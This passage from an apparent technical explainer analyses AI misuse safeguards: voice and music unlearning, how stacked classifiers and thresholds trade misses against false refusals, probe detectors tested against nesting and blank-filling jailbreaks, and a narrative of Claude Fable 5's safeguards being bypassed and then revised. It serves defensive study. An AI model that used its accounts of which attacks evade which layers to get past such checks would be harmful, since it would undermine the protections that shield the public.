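3. Continue ordinary training on everyone else.

Similarity to the ten blocked speakers fell to 0.169, about the same as between two different people. For other speakers, it fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. Human listeners rated similarity to the blocked speakers at 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44.

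The method did much worse when another group tested it on a different generator, F5-TTS. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) reported that similarity to blocked speakers fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, while similarity for permitted speakers also dropped, from 0.678 to 0.549. They were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned this one as carefully, but the result suggests that success on VoiceBox doesn't guarantee success on other generators.

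Their own method, TruS, requires no training and does not change the model's weights. During generation, it finds the direction in which the blocked speaker's activations differ from an average speaker's. It subtracts that direction as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction, but 1.2 times as strongly. This lowered similarity to 0.477, and to 0.488 for speakers the model had never encountered. The researchers assumed that TruS would never act on a permitted speaker, so they reused the original model's scores for that group, but a real service would first have to recognise who is speaking.

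Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested removal on larger groups, using the StyleTTS2 generator. The table shows how well each approach separated permitted from blocked voices. A score of 1 means the output always resembled the sample recording more closely for permitted speakers than for blocked ones, and 0.5 means no separation.

| Blocked speakers | Simple filter | Filter with perfect recognition | Best edited model |
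|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

Editing the model worked better than even a perfect filter when one speaker was blocked, but this advantage disappeared as more speakers were blocked. At 100 blocked speakers, the best edited model also copied permitted voices less faithfully, with similarity down from 0.87 to 0.78. The researchers suggest that voices are so similar that pushing the output away from one blocked speaker moves it towards another.

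Lertpetchpun and colleagues favour editing the model because anyone with the weights can bypass a filter. This is a good reason to edit open-weight models, but a hosted service with many people to protect would probably gain more from better speaker recognition. The case for editing open-weight models is also incomplete, because none of these figures comes from a test in which someone fine-tuned the edited model to restore a removed voice.

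### Music generators

There is even less evidence on music. *No Encore* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping group, reports preliminary results from trying to make MusicGen, a text-to-music model, forget roughly 500 pieces from its training data. One method trained the model to get worse at producing those pieces, and the other paired their descriptions with random targets.

Both did more damage to other music than to the pieces they targeted. Damage was measured by how far generated music differs statistically from real music, with lower scores being better. The score rose from 3.3 to 3.9 for the targeted pieces, and from 4.9 to between 9.5 and 9.9 for a separate collection that was supposed to be unaffected. The edited models still produced the same broad kinds of music as the pieces they were meant to forget.

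The experiment used the small version of one model and targeted individual pieces, so it is weak evidence about removing a singer's voice or a composer's style. It also doesn't establish what removal should cover. According to the researchers, melody, rhythm, timbre and performance all contribute to a piece, and the line between copying and permissible influence is hard to draw.

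## Combining the layers and setting their thresholds

An operator who runs several of these layers together needs to know how often all of them miss the same harmful request and how often at least one of them stops a harmless request.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose a service blocks an exchange when either of two layers flags it. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of harmful exchanges that the layers miss, and f₁ and f₂ their false refusal rates. If the layers make their errors independently, then

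- Combined miss rate = m₁ × m₂
- Combined false refusal rate = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂.

The last term is tiny when both rates are low, so misses multiply while false refusals nearly add.

In a hypothetical example, a hosted text assistant handles 10 million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful. Its input classifier misses 20% of the harmful exchanges, its exchange classifier misses 10%, and each wrongly flags 0.05% of innocent ones. The input classifier stops 800 harmful exchanges, the exchange classifier stops 180 of the remaining 200, and 20 get through. Together they also block about 10,000 innocent exchanges, twice as many as either would alone.

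A third layer as good as the exchange classifier would stop 18 of the remaining 20 harmful exchanges and wrongly block about 5,000 more harmless ones. The input classifier makes about 6 wrong blocks for each harmful exchange it stops. The exchange classifier makes about 28 for each additional harmful exchange it stops, and the third layer would make about 278, which may still be worth it for a weapons filter.

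A service can instead block only when both layers agree, as a cascade does. The combined miss rate in this example rises to 28%, but the service blocks only two or three innocent exchanges in the 10 million.

An operator has to divide the false refusals it can tolerate between the layers. Suppose allowing an extra 0.01 percentage points of false refusals would cut the input classifier's misses from 20% to 18%, or the exchange classifier's from 10% to 8%. Allowing them in the input classifier would lower the combined miss rate from 2% to 1.8%, while allowing them in the exchange classifier would lower it to 1.6%. The extra false refusals help most in the layer where they remove the largest fraction of the remaining misses. By the same reasoning, a second layer is worth adding only if it reduces misses more than lowering the first layer's threshold would. In the example, the exchange classifier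 alone would have to miss no more than 2% at a false refusal rate of 0.1% to match the pair.

### When both layers miss the same requests

Errors are seldom fully independent, because a request that is hard for one classifier is often hard for another. With ρ for the correlation between the two layers' misses,

- Combined miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

For the text assistant, the square root is 0.12. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the combined miss rate from 2% to 3.2%, so 32 harmful exchanges get through instead of 20. At a correlation of one third, 60 get through. The highest correlation possible with these miss rates is about 0.67, which lets 100 through. At that level, the input classifier catches nothing that the exchange classifier would have missed, but it can still block additional harmless exchanges.

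Overlap between false refusals has the opposite effect. If both layers flag the same toxicologist, the service wrongly refuses one person instead of two, and the total can fall from 10,000 towards 5,000.

Layers that check different material tend to overlap less, and OpenAI's checks on prompts and on finished pictures were nearly independent. But that result comes from a fixed list of prompts. McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found that an attack aimed at each layer in turn succeeded 71% of the time against a pipeline that had completely stopped a standard attack.

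### Two detectors on a diffusion language model

In *Beyond the Prompt* (November 2026), Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues measured how much two detectors improve when combined. They used diffusion language models, which start with a response of all blanks and fill in many at a time over several rounds. Such a model computes activations for every position in the response before it chooses any words. The researchers trained one probe on the activations for the prompt and another on those for the blank response, using 2,048 undisguised requests, half of them harmful.

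They then tested nine sets of harmful prompts, eight of which used jailbreaks. The table gives results for LLaDA-8B, their main model. The nesting attack hides a request inside a harmless-looking task, and the blank-filling attack exploits how diffusion models complete text.

| Defence | Attack success, average | Nesting attack | Blank-filling attack | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, science, maths and coding |
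|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.29% | 100% | 97.14% | 12.22% | 0% |
| Prompt probe | 11.27% | 23.33% | 63.43% | 12.22% | 0.37% |
| Response probe | 11.58% | 39.44% | 6.29% | 20.00% | 0.19% |
| Block if either fires | 3.74% | 18.89% | 6.29% | 20.00% | 0.56% |
| Joint score | 3.31% | 14.44% | 8.57% | 15.56% | 0.74% |

When either probe could trigger a block, average attack success fell from 63.29% to 3.74%, but refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 12.22% to 20.00%. The response probe caused the entire rise, since the prompt probe added no refusals on XSTest.

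Most of the gain came from covering different kinds of attack. Using the better probe on each of the nine sets would have given an average of 4.35%, and the combination improved on that by only 0.6 points. Within one kind of attack, the probes often missed the same prompts. The nesting attack always worked on the undefended model. If the probes' errors had been independent, about 9.2% of its prompts would have gotten through, but 18.89% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.47 between the errors.

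The joint score, which the researchers call ReFuse, averages the two probes' scores before making any decision:

- s = λ × p_prompt + (1 − λ) × p_response
- Block if s ≥ τ.

ReFuse sets the weight λ and the threshold τ together, using examples kept out of training, to balance missed harmful requests against refused harmless ones. Suppose that λ is 0.5, so the joint score is the average of the two probes' scores, that τ is 0.4, and that each probe on its own fires at 0.5. A harmful request that scores 0.45 on both probes would get past a rule that needs at least one to fire, but its joint score is 0.45, so ReFuse blocks it. A safe prompt that scores 0.1 and 0.6 sets off one probe, but its joint score is 0.35, so it passes. Averaging can hurt when only one probe picks up evidence of harm. The prompt probe barely detects the blank-filling attack, and including its low scores raised that attack's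 success rate from 6.29% to 8.57%.

On XSTest, the joint score refused 28 of 180 safe prompts, compared with 36 for the either-fires rule and 22 with no defence. It did worse on the science, maths and coding questions by one prompt in 540. Some of its advantage may come from tuning, because Hazimeh and colleagues searched for the best settings for the joint score but not for the either-fires rule. On another model, Dream-7B, the joint score lowered attack success from 15.57% to 13.23% but did not improve results on XSTest. The nesting attack still worked 87% of the time on Dream-7B because both probes missed nearly all of it.

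The researchers also let an attacker see the joint score and rewrite each request for up to nine rounds. This attack succeeded on 11.11% of the targets, compared with 0.56% for the ordinary version. They did not test attacks that use the probes' gradients, which would probably do better. The results also apply only imperfectly to ordinary assistants, because a model that writes from left to right has no activations for words it hasn't reached yet.

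### How low to set a threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, C_M the damage from missing a harmful exchange, and C_F the damage from blocking an innocent one. Letting the exchange through has an expected cost of p × C_M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F. Blocking is therefore better when

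- p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the service should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even one that is 99.8% likely to be innocent. If the service sends blocked users to a weaker model instead of refusing, and a wrong block is then a fifth as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.02%. A more dangerous model makes a miss worse, which raises C_M and lowers the threshold further.

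The formula assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the exchanges scored at 1% are harmful. Harmful exchanges are too rare for anyone to check this well at very low scores, and nobody has a firm figure for C_M when the harm involves a weapon. In practice, developers choose a cautious threshold and revise it.

### Claude Fable 5, June to December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, available to a small group of approved organisations. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using Claude's answers to train a rival model), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 because it judged that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the whole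 release. It said fewer than 5% of sessions included a fallback. If each session had 20 requests and requests were flagged independently, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

The classifiers also had an unusually wide "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that they block on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this catches more undisguised requests and makes jailbreaks less damaging. Suppose a request for an attack tool scores 0.95 and a disguise lowers the score by 0.4. The disguised request would pass a threshold of 0.6 but not one of 0.3. A request to find a common bug might score only 0.5, so with the same disguise it would score 0.1 and pass either threshold. With a wide margin, many jailbreaks would therefore work only for requests in the margin, although one that lowered every score far enough would defeat any margin.

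Before the launch, outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test.

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

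Anthropic argues that the technique reached only the safety margin. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also says that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are very strong.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so the classifier may be less effective against a reworked version. The benefit of blocking is also unclear, because blocked requests go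 to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Only Opus 4.8's own safeguards could then prevent it from doing so.

Around the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, however often it works. The scale therefore accounts for added capability, which the attack success rate leaves out, but a developer has a reason to give jailbreaks of its own model low scores.

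Users meanwhile complained about false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests tripped the safeguards and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task. On August 7, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. With advice from outside experts, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then used the new rules to produce training data. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now reach Fable 5, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

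The 85% figure reflects both a more accurate classifier and a narrower policy. Anthropic chose to block nearly all biology at launch, then narrowed that policy in August. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those with either legitimate or harmful uses), but it doesn't report what share of them it catches. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new version lets more harmful requests through.

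The cybersecurity safeguards changed in a similar way. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises users of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Such searches were most of what the Amazon technique obtained in June. Writing exploits, testing networks by breaking into them, and scanning compiled programs for weaknesses still trigger a fallback.

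On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause was stricter than Anthropic's approach in June, when it made up for an imprecise classifier with a wide margin and released the model anyway. The quoted passage doesn't specify whether the classifiers missed too many attacks, blocked too many harmless requests, or both.

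### What to do with a flagged request

A classifier's verdict doesn't have to lead to a refusal. The operator has at least five choices.

| Response | Effect on false refusals | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Each wrong block denies the user the whole answer | That the attempt failed and needs rewording |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Just as many wrong blocks, but each does less damage | The same, if the service shows a notice, plus whatever the weaker model will say |
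| Answer in part | Fewer outright refusals, but some harmless questions get thinner answers | General information, and roughly where the limit lies |
| Ask for verified access | Fewer for verified users, no change for others | That the subject is restricted, and that a verified account is worth stealing |
| Review later | None | Nothing at the time, but the attacker has the content |

Vaguer refusal messages barely slowed the attacker in Bayoumi and colleagues' test, so a service that wants to reveal nothing would have to hide the block itself. Anthropic did this at Fable 5's launch for some requests about AI development, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). A researcher wrongly caught by such a measure gets a poor answer and has no reason to appeal or try another model.

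Falling back to another model works best for single questions. In long automated tasks, switching models can spoil all the work done so far. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task that triggered the safeguards. *Behold Mythos!* reports that developers can set Fable 5 either to refuse or to hand over to Opus 4.8. Someone running an unattended process may prefer a clear refusal to an answer of uncertain quality.

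A classifier returns only a score, so only a model can give a partial answer. A service can combine the two by passing flagged requests to a model trained in safe completion. Its operator then has to count unhelpful answers as well as refusals, or the false refusal rate will understate how often the service fails users with legitimate requests. Partial answers can also reveal too much, as Fable 5.1's practical advice on drugs did.

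Honest and malicious users may send identical text, a problem that verified access can address but no threshold can solve. Anthropic puts penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit writing in a "high-risk dual use" category, where whether the work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what permission. In the threshold formula, checking a user's identity and employer lowers p for everything that user sends, so the service can allow requests that it would block from a stranger.

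Anthropic loosens the safeguards for verified users only in their own field. A biologist in its Life Sciences Verification Program can use Mythos 5.1 for professional research, but the cybersecurity safeguards stay on. A separate programme covers people who defend computer systems. Verification leaves out students, hobbyists and small laboratories that can't easily prove their credentials, and at its launch only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Verification also makes stolen accounts and dishonest employees more dangerous, so verified traffic still needs some monitoring.

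Later review requires the provider to keep conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic, including business customers' traffic, be stored for 30 days so that it could find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. The stored data also helps it find and correct false alarms. After customers objected, Anthropic designed a system that keeps the data on the customers' own cloud infrastructure and, by default, leaves any human review to them. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retained. For their traffic, the service must rely almost entirely on decisions made during the conversation.
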